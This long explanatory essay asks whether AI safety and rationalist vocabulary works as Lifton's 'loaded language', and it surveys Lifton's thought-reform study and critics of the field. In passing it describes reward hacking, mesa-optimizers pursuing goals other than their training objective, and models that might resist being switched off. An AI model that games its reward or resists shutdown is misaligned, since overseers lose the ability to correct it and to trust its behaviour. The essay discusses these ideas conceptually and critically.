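# Is AI safety vocabulary "loaded language"? The charge of thought-terminating clichés, examined

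## AI safety, the rationalist community and their vocabulary

AI safety is a field of research that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Several of its best-known terms began on internet forums, among people who call themselves rationalists. Some critics of the field and the rationalist community say their coined vocabulary is harmful because people use it in place of thinking and to show who belongs. They think it works like the "loaded language" that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described in 1961 as a feature of groups that claim total authority over their members.

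Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which group they mean. A research field, a social movement and a few small breakaway groups share parts of this vocabulary, but they differ greatly in size and habits.

### The field and the community

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including company procedures and government standards. It uses "AI alignment" for one technical problem within that effort: keeping the objectives and behaviour of a very capable system compatible with human values, even in conditions far from those of its training. The daily work is often more modest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) sorts technical research into four areas. Some researchers assess risks, for example by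 measuring how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Others design systems that behave as specified, and others monitor systems already in use and intervene when something goes wrong. The fourth area, which became a separate heading in 2026, is resilience: preparing society for the failures and misuse that happen anyway.

Accounts of the field's origins differ. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence. It then credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, with turning that worry into a research agenda. One of the five problems in the 2016 paper was "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field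 further back, to technology ethics and the engineering study of industrial accidents. Each account fits part of the field, and the critics' charge mostly concerns the part that descends from Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, the forum at the centre of the rationalist community, in 2009. It was an offshoot of a group blog where he had been publishing long essays on how to reason well. According to the EA Forum entry on the community, its interests include Bayesian epistemology (adjusting how strongly one believes something as evidence comes in), cognitive bias and existential risk. Many members live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some share houses there. AI was not always the main subject. According to a jargon list on LessWrong, Yudkowsky temporarily banned discussion of AI when the forum opened, and members began calling it the topic that must not be named.

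Effective altruism is a separate movement, whose name dates from 2011. Its followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many of them give to global health or farm-animal welfare. Others concluded that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else, and many of those turned to AI as a result. The three groups overlap. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, and donors sympathetic to effective altruism have paid for a lot of safety research. But many rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and vice versa.

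The field has since outgrown both movements. In 2019 the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety, five of which had a tie to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026 two of those conferences accepted 999, about one paper in twelve. Of the 954 whose full text was available, 150 had such a tie. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the search for ties missed some, so the exact shares deserve little weight. A researcher with no such tie may also read LessWrong regularly. Still, only a very large error would reverse the trend.

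The Singapore document by Casper and colleagues also drew on a wide group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei and the Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded rationalist organisations, was another contributor, so the field still overlaps with the rationalist community. *Studying People to Study AI* cites scholars who think the field's ties to effective altruism and rationalism made it ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. The paper describes the field's later spread into governance and system safety as a response to that criticism.

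The charge of loaded language has three possible targets. The smallest are splinter groups such as the Zizians, a handful of people who broke with the Bay Area rationalists and whom the authorities suspect of involvement in four murders, and Leverage Research, an organisation that developed alongside the community. The second is the rationalist community itself, with its forum, meetups and shared reading. The largest is AI safety as a field of research, most of whose recent authors may never have attended a meetup. Evidence that a splinter group controlled its members through language would be serious, but readers could infer little from it about a doctoral student in Singapore who uses "alignment" in a paper title.

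### Six terms

There is no agreement on who coined the term **alignment**. Navaie credits Bostrom with first setting out the idea as a separate research agenda, in work from 2011 and 2014. Casper and colleagues define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and they warn that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) instead defines misalignment, as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Those humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so the definition is broad. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, used the term in September 2026, writing that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", "I expect we will permanently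 lose control of it."

**P(doom)** means the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It borrows the notation of probability theory, in which P(A) is the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write it, in a LessWrong comment of May 2009. Tyler was a sceptic, and asked in the comment why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. A typical sentence today would be "My p(doom) is about 10%, but I could easily be wrong." Speakers differ on what counts as doom. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

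That looseness mattered less when only specialists used the term. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes such talk as a "probabilistic dialect". Inside a laboratory, a figure of 10% can express deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but people outside hear it as they would an aircraft maker's warning that a plane had a 10% chance of crashing.

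**Takeoff** is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. The metaphor is an aircraft leaving the runway, and the usual question is how long the transition would take. Yudkowsky was writing about a "hard takeoff" in the 2000s, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divided the possibilities into slow (decades or longer), moderate (months or years) and fast (days or less). Forum users also say "FOOM", which imitates the sound of something going up very quickly. Someone might use the term by saying, "In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to pass laws."

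Bostrom proposed the **orthogonality thesis** in a 2012 paper. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so moving along one produces no movement along the other. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't estimate what engineers are likely to build. Someone might say, "Given the orthogonality thesis, we can't assume that a more intelligent system will be kinder."

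**Infohazard** is short for "information hazard", which Bostrom defined in 2011 as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The standard examples are straightforward, such as instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. Someone might write, "The team judged the gene sequence an infohazard and left it out of the article."

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and four co-authors, introduced the term **mesa-optimizer**, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Training a model is a kind of search, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. The result might be a bundle of fixed responses, or it might be a mesa-optimizer, a model that carries out its own search by comparing possible actions against an internal standard. That standard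 may not match the one the developers used for scoring. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. A researcher might write, "If this model is a mesa-optimizer, we can't infer its goal from good test scores."

"Mesa-optimizer" is also a suggestive name, a technical label whose everyday meaning implies more than anyone has shown. "Optimizer" suggests something that wants a result and works towards it. A reader can absorb that picture before seeing any evidence that a particular model searches internally for ways to reach a goal. Bengio and colleagues list a plainer related term, "goal misgeneralisation", for a system that learns a goal consistent with its training data and then generalises it wrongly to new data. That term still implies that the system has a goal, but not that it runs an internal search.

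### Three layers of vocabulary

These six are mostly research terms that appear in papers and official glossaries, usually with a definition. Rationalist forums also have their own informal vocabulary. To "update" is to change one's beliefs when new evidence arrives. A "mind-killer" is a topic, above all politics, that reliably produces biased discussion. An "ugh field" surrounds a subject that a person has learned to avoid thinking about. People use these words about their jobs and love lives as readily as about AI. Sheon Han, in *Rat Traps*, finds "updating", "ugh field" and "orthogonal" all over Silicon Valley and thinks rationalist members drained such terms of meaning by parroting them.

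The forum's users noticed early that this layer of vocabulary could keep people out. On the discussion page for the LessWrong list, a self-described newbie argued for including ordinary philosophical words such as "deontology", because newcomers who did not know them were "excluded unnecessarily from the conversation". In 2012 another user asked how to define "phyg", then a common word on the site, without the page appearing in the wrong search results. "Phyg" is "cult" with each letter shifted thirteen places in the alphabet. So members were discussing the accusation of being a cult often enough to need a word for it, and they chose a word outsiders could not understand.

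Small groups add their own terms to the shared vocabulary. The Zizians, for example, had a theory that the two hemispheres of one brain can hold different values, and they described it in terms that only readers of their leader's blog would understand.

A single word can belong to all three layers. In Navaie, "infohazard" is part of a procedure in which reviewers decide how much of a safety finding to disclose, on a four-level scale. On LessWrong the idea became notorious after 2010, when a user posted a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Yudkowsky considered the post a potential infohazard and banned discussion of it for five years. Some rationalists later applied the same label to the writings of the Zizians' leader. The definition hardly changed between these uses, but they differed in who got to apply the word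 and whether anybody could appeal.

### Jargon, technical terms, loaded words and clichés

Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because "loaded language" sounds like it means any strange or emotive words.

Jargon is vocabulary that insiders share and outsiders do not readily understand. When a cook calls out "eighty-six the salmon", the waiters know that the salmon has run out and the diners do not, but the phrase does not impair anyone's thinking.

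A technical term, such as "blood alcohol concentration", has a stated definition that lets people make claims, dispute them and test them. A driver who disagrees with a reading can ask for a second test, and everyone knows what result would settle the matter. Much technical vocabulary is also jargon, at least until the public learns it.

A loaded word, in the ordinary sense, conveys a feeling as well as a meaning. "Snitch" and "witness" can describe the same person giving the same statement to the police. By choosing one, the speaker tells the listener how to feel about that person, but the listener can still ask whether the statement was true.

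A thought-terminating cliché is a short, definitive-sounding phrase that people use to end inquiry into a hard question. "Everything happens for a reason" is a familiar example. It may be a clumsy attempt to comfort a grieving friend, but when said to a relative who wants to know why the hospital missed the diagnosis, it shuts down a question that has an answer. Because the same words can be used in both ways, a list of suspicious phrases cannot identify thought-terminating clichés. Identifying one requires looking at whether people stop pursuing the question after somebody says it.

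"P(doom)" fits several categories at once. It is jargon, it looks like a technical term but has no single fixed definition, and "doom" is a heavily loaded word. But it would be a thought-terminating cliché only if people used the number to stop an argument about AI risk, and they can just as easily use it to start one by asking how someone arrived at their estimate.

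## What Lifton meant by "loading the language"

"Loading the Language" is the heading of a one-page passage, approximately, in Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). Most of the book's roughly 500 pages are about people the Chinese Communists had tried to convert. Readers who don't know what happened to those people can easily misread the passage, because the words it describes frightened them partly for reasons that had little to do with vocabulary.

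### The study in Hong Kong

Lifton was an American Air Force psychiatrist who had helped examine prisoners of war returning from Korea. In January 1954 he stopped in Hong Kong on his way home. Western diplomats and scholars there told him about missionaries who had confessed in Chinese prisons to being spies and who no longer knew what they believed, and about students who had publicly denounced their parents. He had planned a short visit but stayed for seventeen months.

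The official Chinese name for the programme behind these stories was *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, which Lifton translated as "thought reform". It consisted of confession, in which people exposed and renounced the evil in their past, and re-education, in which they remade themselves in the Communist image. The Party ran the programme in prisons, universities, offices and peasant organisations, and it combined threats with a moral appeal that many people found inspiring. Its leaders described it as a cure, and in a 1942 speech Mao Zedong compared correcting a comrade's errors to operating on a man with appendicitis.

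Lifton interviewed forty people. Twenty-five were Westerners, thirteen of them missionaries, who had been held in Chinese prisons. He usually met them within days of their release and spent fifteen to twenty hours with each. The other fifteen were Chinese, most of them students or recent students, who had gone through thought reform a few years earlier and had since left for Hong Kong. He spoke no Chinese and needed an interpreter for eleven of them.

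Lifton acknowledged that this group was unusual. He called the Chinese interviewees "thought reform failures", since anyone the programme had won over was still in China. He had no comparison group and could not test how people reasoned before and after the programme. His interviews are therefore good evidence of what thought reform felt like, but much weaker evidence of how many people it changed or how much of the change came from language. Scholars have argued about brainwashing and the power of group language ever since.

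### The eight criteria

In chapter 22 Lifton generalised from China to any environment that claims complete authority over its members' beliefs and experience. He called such an environment totalist, and he proposed eight criteria for recognising one:

- Milieu control: the group controls what its members see, hear and say, and tries to reach their private thoughts as well.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events and feelings so that they appear spontaneous, and justify this by a higher purpose.
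- The demand for purity: the group divides the world into absolute good and absolute evil, and members must root out the evil in themselves.
- The cult of confession: members must keep confessing, even to things they have not done.
- The "sacred science": the group treats its doctrine as both the final moral truth and an exact science, so nobody may question its basic assumptions.
- Loading the language: members speak and think in stock phrases that settle every question in advance.
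- Doctrine over person: when someone's experience contradicts the doctrine, the doctrine wins.
- The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist and who does not.

### The passage on language

Lifton says that totalist language is characterised by the thought-terminating cliché, a phrase that compresses the most complicated human problems and becomes "the start and finish of any ideological analysis". His example is "bourgeois mentality". If someone in China in the early 1950s wanted to express a personal view, explore an alternative idea or find some balance in a political judgement, other people could call that wish "bourgeois mentality" and so condemn it without discussing it.

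Lifton added that such clichés also work as what the rhetorician Richard Weaver called "ultimate terms". These are either "god terms", which stand for ultimate good, or "devil terms", which stand for ultimate evil, and neither kind seems to need an argument. In thought reform, the god terms included "progressive", "liberation" and "proletarian standpoint", and the devil terms included "capitalist", "imperialist" and "bourgeois". Weaver, who was not writing about China, thought "progress" was the god term of his own age. His other examples included "science", "fact" and "modern".

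Lifton borrowed another phrase, "the language of nonthought", from the literary critic Lionel Trilling, whose subject was even further removed from Chinese prisons. Trilling's passage, which appears in Sententiae Antiquae's *The Language of Non-Thought* (2020), makes fun of people who have absorbed too much psychology. He feared that they would one day be unable to say "They fell in love and married" and would talk instead about reciprocal "libidinal impulses". Such language is pompous and perhaps dulls the speaker's sense of what love is like, but nobody was going to punish people for speaking more plainly.

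Lifton took the social side of his argument from the linguist Edward Sapir, who observed that saying "He talks like us" amounts to saying "He is one of us". A shared vocabulary marks who belongs to a group, and this is as true of sailors, teenagers and Lutherans as of revolutionaries.

One of Lifton's Chinese interviewees, whom he calls Hu Wei-han, had worked with the Communist underground as a student leader and chose to enter a "revolutionary university" near Peking after the Communist victory. His study group of ten met almost all day, every day. After a friendly first few weeks, the members began criticising one another's attitudes in a standard set of terms. "Subjectivism" meant approaching a problem from a personal viewpoint, while "objectivism" meant being too detached from it. "Sentimentalism" meant letting affection for family or friends get in the way of reform. Together, these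 terms covered many of the reasons a student might have for disagreeing with the Party.

At the end of the course each student wrote a life history, which the group and then the officials had to approve. Hu's had to condemn his father, a landowner who had been generous to the local peasants. In the language of the course, both kindness and cruelty counted against a landlord, and Hu argued that his father's generosity was even more reactionary than other landlords' cruelty because good deeds made the ruling class more secure.

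Some years later Hu could not tell Lifton how much of the document he had believed when he wrote it. He said of the official phrases that "you are so accustomed to them that you feel chained". He added that even when he made a mistake, he made it "within the pattern".

But Hu kept thinking. While he was reciting the approved phrases, he came to hate the system. He hid in the library, where the only books were Communist ones, and concluded from Lenin's writings that his treatment followed the doctrine. By the time he met Lifton, he said he could contradict every sentence of his life history. His testimony therefore supports a narrower claim than the word "chained" suggests. The vocabulary made it dangerous for him to say what he thought and hard to sort out what he believed, but he still reached a conclusion that it had no good word for.

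Lifton wrote that not everybody feels chained by loaded language. Some people, he wrote, repeat the jargon more loudly to hide their doubts from themselves and others. Others use the expected clichés in public and look for better words in private. He still thought the imagination suffered in both cases and might waste away from disuse.

### Five conditions

Lifton did not divide the passage into parts, but it contains at least five separate claims, and a critic could prove one of them without proving the rest. The division below is a reading of his text and not his own scheme, although "constriction" is his word:

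- Compression: people reduce a hard problem to a short formula.
- Closure: the formula begins and ends the analysis, so nobody goes on to examine the problem.
- Polarity: the formula sorts people and ideas into good and evil.
- Ownership: the group controls what the words mean, and members cannot propose a different meaning.
- Constriction: members lose other ways of expressing themselves, or become afraid to use them.

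"Bourgeois mentality" meets all five. Suppose a student at Hu's university asks to read an economist the lecturer has just attacked, and a classmate replies that the request shows a bourgeois mentality.

The request raises several questions: whether the lecturer misrepresented the economist, whether the economist is worth reading even if wrong, and whether the economist is so persuasive that a beginner should learn the basics first. The classmate reduces them all to a single fault in the student's character.

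The remark would have been rude but fairly harmless if the group had then returned to the economist's ideas. In the sessions Hu described, people instead went on to examine the speaker's motives and family background. Protesting was unlikely to help, because according to Lifton, totalist groups blame a member's doubts on personal "problems" left over from earlier "bourgeois" influences. The student's objection would have become further evidence for the diagnosis. This closes the discussion especially completely, because the only topic left is what is wrong with the person who raised the question.

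The word "bourgeois" shows this polarity. An idea with that label could not be partly right, so the student could not defend the economist by pointing out that some bourgeois ideas were true. Hu's treatment of his father shows how far people had to take this all-or-nothing judgment.

The student might object that "bourgeois" originally described a social class, and that wanting to read a book has no obvious connection with owning property. In an ordinary seminar this would be a reasonable point, and the classmate would have to answer it. At the revolutionary university, the Party's representatives, known as cadres, had the final say on what such words meant. With the help of eager students, they had already stretched "individualism" to cover any tendency to follow one's own inclinations rather than the Party's path.

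In Communist usage "the people" meant only the approved classes, and everyone else was a reactionary. Some European prisoners used a mock-French pronunciation, "pee-pul", for the Party's meaning and said the word normally when they meant human beings in general. Lifton thought this was more than a practical trick, because it gave the prisoners back a word whose official meaning excluded them.

Constriction takes longer to develop. The student may stop making such requests, or may learn to ask for the economist's book "in order to expose its reactionary errors". After several months, the student may no longer be sure which reason is the real one. Hu finished his course in roughly this state.

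These conditions need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can look for compression and polarity in a glossary. Closure shows only in what people do after someone uses the phrase, and ownership shows in how members respond when one of them suggests another definition. Constriction is the hardest to establish because the people affected may not notice it. Former members are the easiest to ask, but they may have left because they felt it more strongly than most.

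### The limits Lifton set

Lifton wrote that loaded language exists to some degree in every cultural or organisational group, and that "all systems of belief depend upon it". He thought the loading was much more extreme under totalism, because the jargon there expresses the certainties of a sacred science. Since the difference is one of degree, a critic who finds some loaded words in a group still knows very little about how extreme its loading is.

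Jargon alone is even weaker evidence. Technical terms ordinarily exist to compress. When a doctor says "sepsis", one word replaces a long description of how a body is reacting to an infection. Doctors then investigate which infection it is and which drug will treat it. A colleague can disagree and point to a blood test, and anyone on the ward can still say "She has a fever and I don't know why." "Sepsis" therefore meets only one of the five conditions, compression. If the senior doctors humiliated anyone who questioned a diagnosis, the ward would have a serious problem, but the evidence for it would be the humiliation, not the word.

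The same reasoning applies to AI safety vocabulary. Besides listing unfamiliar or emotive terms, a critic would have to show that people use them to end discussion, that someone stops members from redefining them, and that members can no longer do without them.

Lifton also meant the eight criteria to work together. He wrote that the more clearly an environment shows all of them, the more it resembles totalism. Hu's university shows why the combination matters. Students needed a special reason to leave the grounds. Study group leaders, including Hu, reported on their members to a cadre at least once a day. Each student's approved life history went into a permanent file that followed them from job to job after graduation. Hu watched a crowd of about 3,000 denounce one student who had refused to change, and there were rumours that others had gone to prison. "Bourgeois mentality" was a frightening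 phrase there because the accusation could ruin someone's life, whereas a person who heard it from a friend in Paris could have argued or gone home.

Lifton's treatment of his own profession is a useful model for applying the criterion to a field of research. He had trained at a psychoanalytic institute in Boston, and he asked whether such institutes might load the language by overusing their favourite technical terms. The same institute treated its trainees as patients, taught them the theory and decided whether they could join the profession, so a trainee who doubted the theory had reason to keep quiet. Lifton thought there was a real danger of intellectual conformity, but he concluded that the training never came close to thought reform and that the accusation "psychoanalysis is brainwashing" was false. Analysts could criticise their field and change it. He pointed out that in 1937 the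 president of the American Psychoanalytic Association had urged his colleagues to stop behaving like a "movement".

Lifton reached a similar view of universities. He imagined a graduate department whose authoritarian head allows only one approach to the subject, and whose students feel guilty for suspecting that a rival theory might be better. He thought this was as close as education normally comes to totalism. But he thought it differed in an important way, because the students could eventually choose a life outside the doctrine.

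Lifton warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading", since no environment is completely totalist and many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs. Some environments come very close to totalism but leave other paths open to their members, and he believed these could offer unusual intellectual and emotional depth. A group may therefore have an intense shared vocabulary and still be good for many of its members.

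Some of Lifton's qualifications do not help the defence. He observed that totalism tends to come and go, and is most common early in a movement's life. He thought that if it had ever been prominent in a group, it could return even after a long period of moderation, so a few relaxed years would not prove that such a group had become safe. He also set no threshold for any of the criteria, so two careful observers could disagree about the same group.

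### How the phrase spread

Chapter 22 became popular with readers Lifton had not expected. In a preface to the 1989 edition, he recalled hearing that people were using the chapter to "deprogram" recruits as new religious groups multiplied in the late 1970s and 1980s. He then heard that leaders of such groups were studying it too, supposedly to avoid the patterns it described. In the same preface he defined a "cult" by three features. It has a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes an object of worship, it uses patterns like those of thought reform (including loaded language), and the people at the top exploit those below them.

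People now use "thought-terminating cliché" without reference to the other seven criteria, and largely without the rest of the passage on language. They apply it to almost any glib saying that cuts a conversation short, such as "It is what it is" or "Boys will be boys". Steven Hassan, who writes about cults and considered Lifton a mentor, comes close to this everyday meaning in the subtitle of his article *Breaking Through Thought-Terminating Clichés* (Hassan, 2025), "Engaging With Statements That Stop Critical Thought". The rationalists' own term "semantic stopsign", for an answer that signals people to stop asking questions, has much the same meaning.

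The everyday meaning keeps compression and closure but drops polarity, ownership and constriction. "It is what it is" doesn't identify an enemy, no organisation decides what it means, and anyone can reply "It doesn't have to be" without risking their career.

An argument can go wrong by using both meanings. A critic might observe that a group's members use thought-terminating clichés, add that Lifton found them in totalist environments, and conclude that the group resembles a cult. The observation uses the everyday meaning, which fits almost any office or family, while Lifton meant clichés that belong to a system that controls its members in other ways too. The conclusion follows only if the critic uses Lifton's meaning throughout, which requires much more evidence about the group.

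Lifton had seen a similar thing happen to the word "brainwashing". The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced it as a translation of a Chinese colloquialism, and people soon applied it to whatever they disliked. Southern segregationists said that supporters of racial equality, including the Supreme Court, had fallen for "left-wing brainwashing". One prominent American returned from Moscow claiming that the Russians were brainwashing pregnant women into natural childbirth. Lifton opened his book with these examples and complained that such loose use had made the word a rallying point for fear and irresponsible accusation. He was tempted to drop the subject, but decided that this would mean ignoring a real programme that had harmed people. He offered the eight criteria as a more careful way to answer the question he kept hearing, "Isn't this just like 'brainwashing'?"

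## Who makes the charge, and how the argument runs

Few critics of AI safety's vocabulary mention Lifton, and most people who call the field a cult say little about its vocabulary. The complaints from both groups range from irritation at unnecessary jargon to the claim that a sect in Berkeley is behind a whole area of research.

### Needless new names

The mildest complaint is about the rationalist community. *LessWrong*, an article in the sceptical, volunteer-edited online encyclopedia RationalWiki, describes an insular culture "heavy with its own peculiar jargon". It traces most of the jargon to the Sequences, a very long series of essays by Yudkowsky that members treat as required reading. The editors think LessWrong users look down on academic philosophy and so end up reinventing it under other names.

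The editors describe LessWrong's terms as a series of "superfluous neologisms". They say the forum uses "requiredism" for what philosophers call "compatibilism", the view that people can have free will even if the laws of physics determine everything they do. Its users also say "the fallacy of gray" for what others call the continuum fallacy, the mistake of denying that two things differ because there is no sharp line between them. For example, some men are bald, even though nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald.

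Such names can keep readers from finding earlier work on an idea, even if nobody means any harm by them. A student who knows compatibilism only as "requiredism" will mostly find Yudkowsky and his readers when looking it up. The student may think that he discovered the idea, and may miss the centuries of objections that a search for "compatibilism" would turn up.

Some LessWrong users reply that an old word brings old confusions, while a new one lets people start afresh. One of them borrows historian of science Thomas Kuhn's example that a chemist and a physicist may disagree about whether a single helium atom is a molecule, because the word means slightly different things in their fields. The same user prefers "steelmanning" (restating an opponent's argument in its strongest form) to the philosophers' "principle of charity", which has more than one meaning.

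The reply suits some words better than others. Yudkowsky chose "requiredism" to say that free will requires determinism, which is a stronger claim than that the two are compatible. But "continuum fallacy" has no obvious unwanted associations that a new term would avoid.

RationalWiki doesn't claim that the jargon stops anyone thinking. It praises the practice of tabooing a word, and says that LessWrong users change their minds in response to a good argument more often than one might expect. It also says that the forum looked less like a cult than it once had, although its users were as like-minded as before.

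### Words that shift their meaning

In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, the blogger Internet of Bugs goes further and accuses safety advocates of changing what their words mean mid-argument. Much of the essay concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The title is their prediction about artificial superintelligence.

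In their introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a system as both smarter than humanity collectively and better than every human at almost every mental task. The blogger points out that these are different. A chess program can beat every living player, but humanity collectively worked out how to build one. Evidence that an AI outperforms each person separately therefore doesn't show that it could outwit all of them together.

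Yudkowsky and Soares also write that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", unlike other software. The blogger thinks they are comparing the wrong things. A chatbot consists of code, which people write, and a model, which is an enormous set of numbers that training produces. Other software also combines code with data. NASA and *Rolling Stone* run very different websites on the same program, WordPress, and most of the difference is in the data. Google's search index is also a vast body of data that computers generated and that nobody could read through and understand, so if that is all "grown" means, plenty of familiar software is grown too.

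This is a good objection to the wording, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's concern. A search index records where to find things, while a model's numbers determine nearly everything a chatbot does, including whether it will help someone make a weapon. Engineers can't find the faulty line and correct it, as they could in ordinary code.

Richard Seymour makes a similar argument about the word "goals" in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that researchers may find it useful to speak as if a model had goals, much as someone might say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. The word then describes a regular pattern in what the machine does. He objects when people then treat the goal as a real cause inside the machine that can generate further goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. In his view, warnings about extinction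 depend on this change in meaning. He calls such warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

Somebody worried about AI could answer that a chess program doesn't want anything either, yet it protects its queen, because it searches for winning moves and losing the queen usually makes winning harder. Researchers can test a language model's behaviour to see whether it would resist being switched off for similar reasons. Seymour is right that calling the model's tendencies "goals" doesn't answer that question, and neither does calling them regularities.

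People who agree about little else object that "alignment" may mean alignment with the values of a small group. According to The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley engineers would be no safeguard. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes most restrictions on AI, asked "Whose human values?" in a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He feared that a small coastal elite would use alignment to decide what everyone else could say.

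The word "alignment" makes the problem sound simpler than it is. A mechanic aligning a car's wheels has one correct position to find, but people disagree about what an AI should do. Even the broad definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't settle whose intentions should prevail.

### Religion and cults

Andreessen's a16z essay also contains one of the best-known versions of the cult charge. He wrote that "AI risk" had developed into a cult with "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs". In support, he quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society and reward a devoted few, and inserted references to AI in square brackets. He bases the charge on people's beliefs about the future and hardly at all on their jargon.

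A definition that broad covers many people, possibly including Andreessen. Later in 2023 he published a manifesto in praise of technology. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* compared it to the Nicene creed because the manifesto uses the words "we believe" 113 times. Andreessen named "patron saints" of his cause and listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of what he saw as a campaign against technology and life. He also argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths and was therefore a form of murder. In Weaver's terms, Andreessen's god term is "technology" and his devil terms include "trust and safety".

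The accusation became more serious in April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI head Sam Altman's gate. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old who had named Yudkowsky as an influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates condemned the attack. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that on the day of the attack, Andreessen posted a photograph of Charles Manson and blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" for their followers' violence.

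Torres thinks Andreessen belongs to the same faith as the people he attacks. Torres grew up an evangelical Christian, became a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body) and later turned against that movement too. In 2023 Torres and Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

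Torres calls this bundle a "secular religion" and compares several of its ideas to Christian ones. The singularity, the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, recalls the Rapture, and people who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, largely agrees. He compares the quarrel between optimists and pessimists about AI to skirmishes between denominations. In The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he writes that computing culture "repeatedly recycles the tropes of traditional religions".

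It is easier to find parallels like these than to work out what they show. A flood forecast can resemble the story of Noah and still be correct.

Robert Evans, a journalist and podcaster, applied Lifton's ideas to AI enthusiasts in a 2024 article for *Rolling Stone*. The podcast version, Global Player's *Tech Bros Have Built A Cult Around AI*, draws on Andreessen's manifesto and on a newsletter by effective accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI quickly and without regulation. Many of these people regard AI safety researchers as their main opponents, so Evans's findings don't necessarily apply to the safety field.

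Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted a new round of essays. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Ian Duncan, 2026) focuses on the community's rituals and its place in the industry. It describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly five hundred people, including employees of AI organisations, heard readings and a choir of twenty-eight while the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point Raymond Arnold, who started the ceremony years earlier, told them, "Guys… I don’t think we’re gonna make it." Arnold helps run LessWrong and has described his role as "village priest".

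In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Josh Marshall, the editor of the political news site Talking Points Memo, calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism "absurd and nonsensical". He says it gives him pause that so many of the people predicting disaster believe in them.

In *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), SE Gyges makes the most sweeping claim. Gyges writes that everybody in the field outside a core group around Yudkowsky is "in effect, a smokescreen" for that group, and that AI safety as a separate science "does not currently exist".

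Gyges's best evidence is Yudkowsky's considerable influence. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in very capable AI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. But the founders' past admiration for a writer doesn't make their employees members of a sect, and most of the safety papers at the 2026 conferences showed no tie to a known safety organisation or funder.

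### Abstraction and present harms

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp argue that abstractions such as "superintelligence" take attention away from harms that AI already causes, for example through discrimination. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They do not accuse anyone of running a cult, and they say they take long-term risks seriously.

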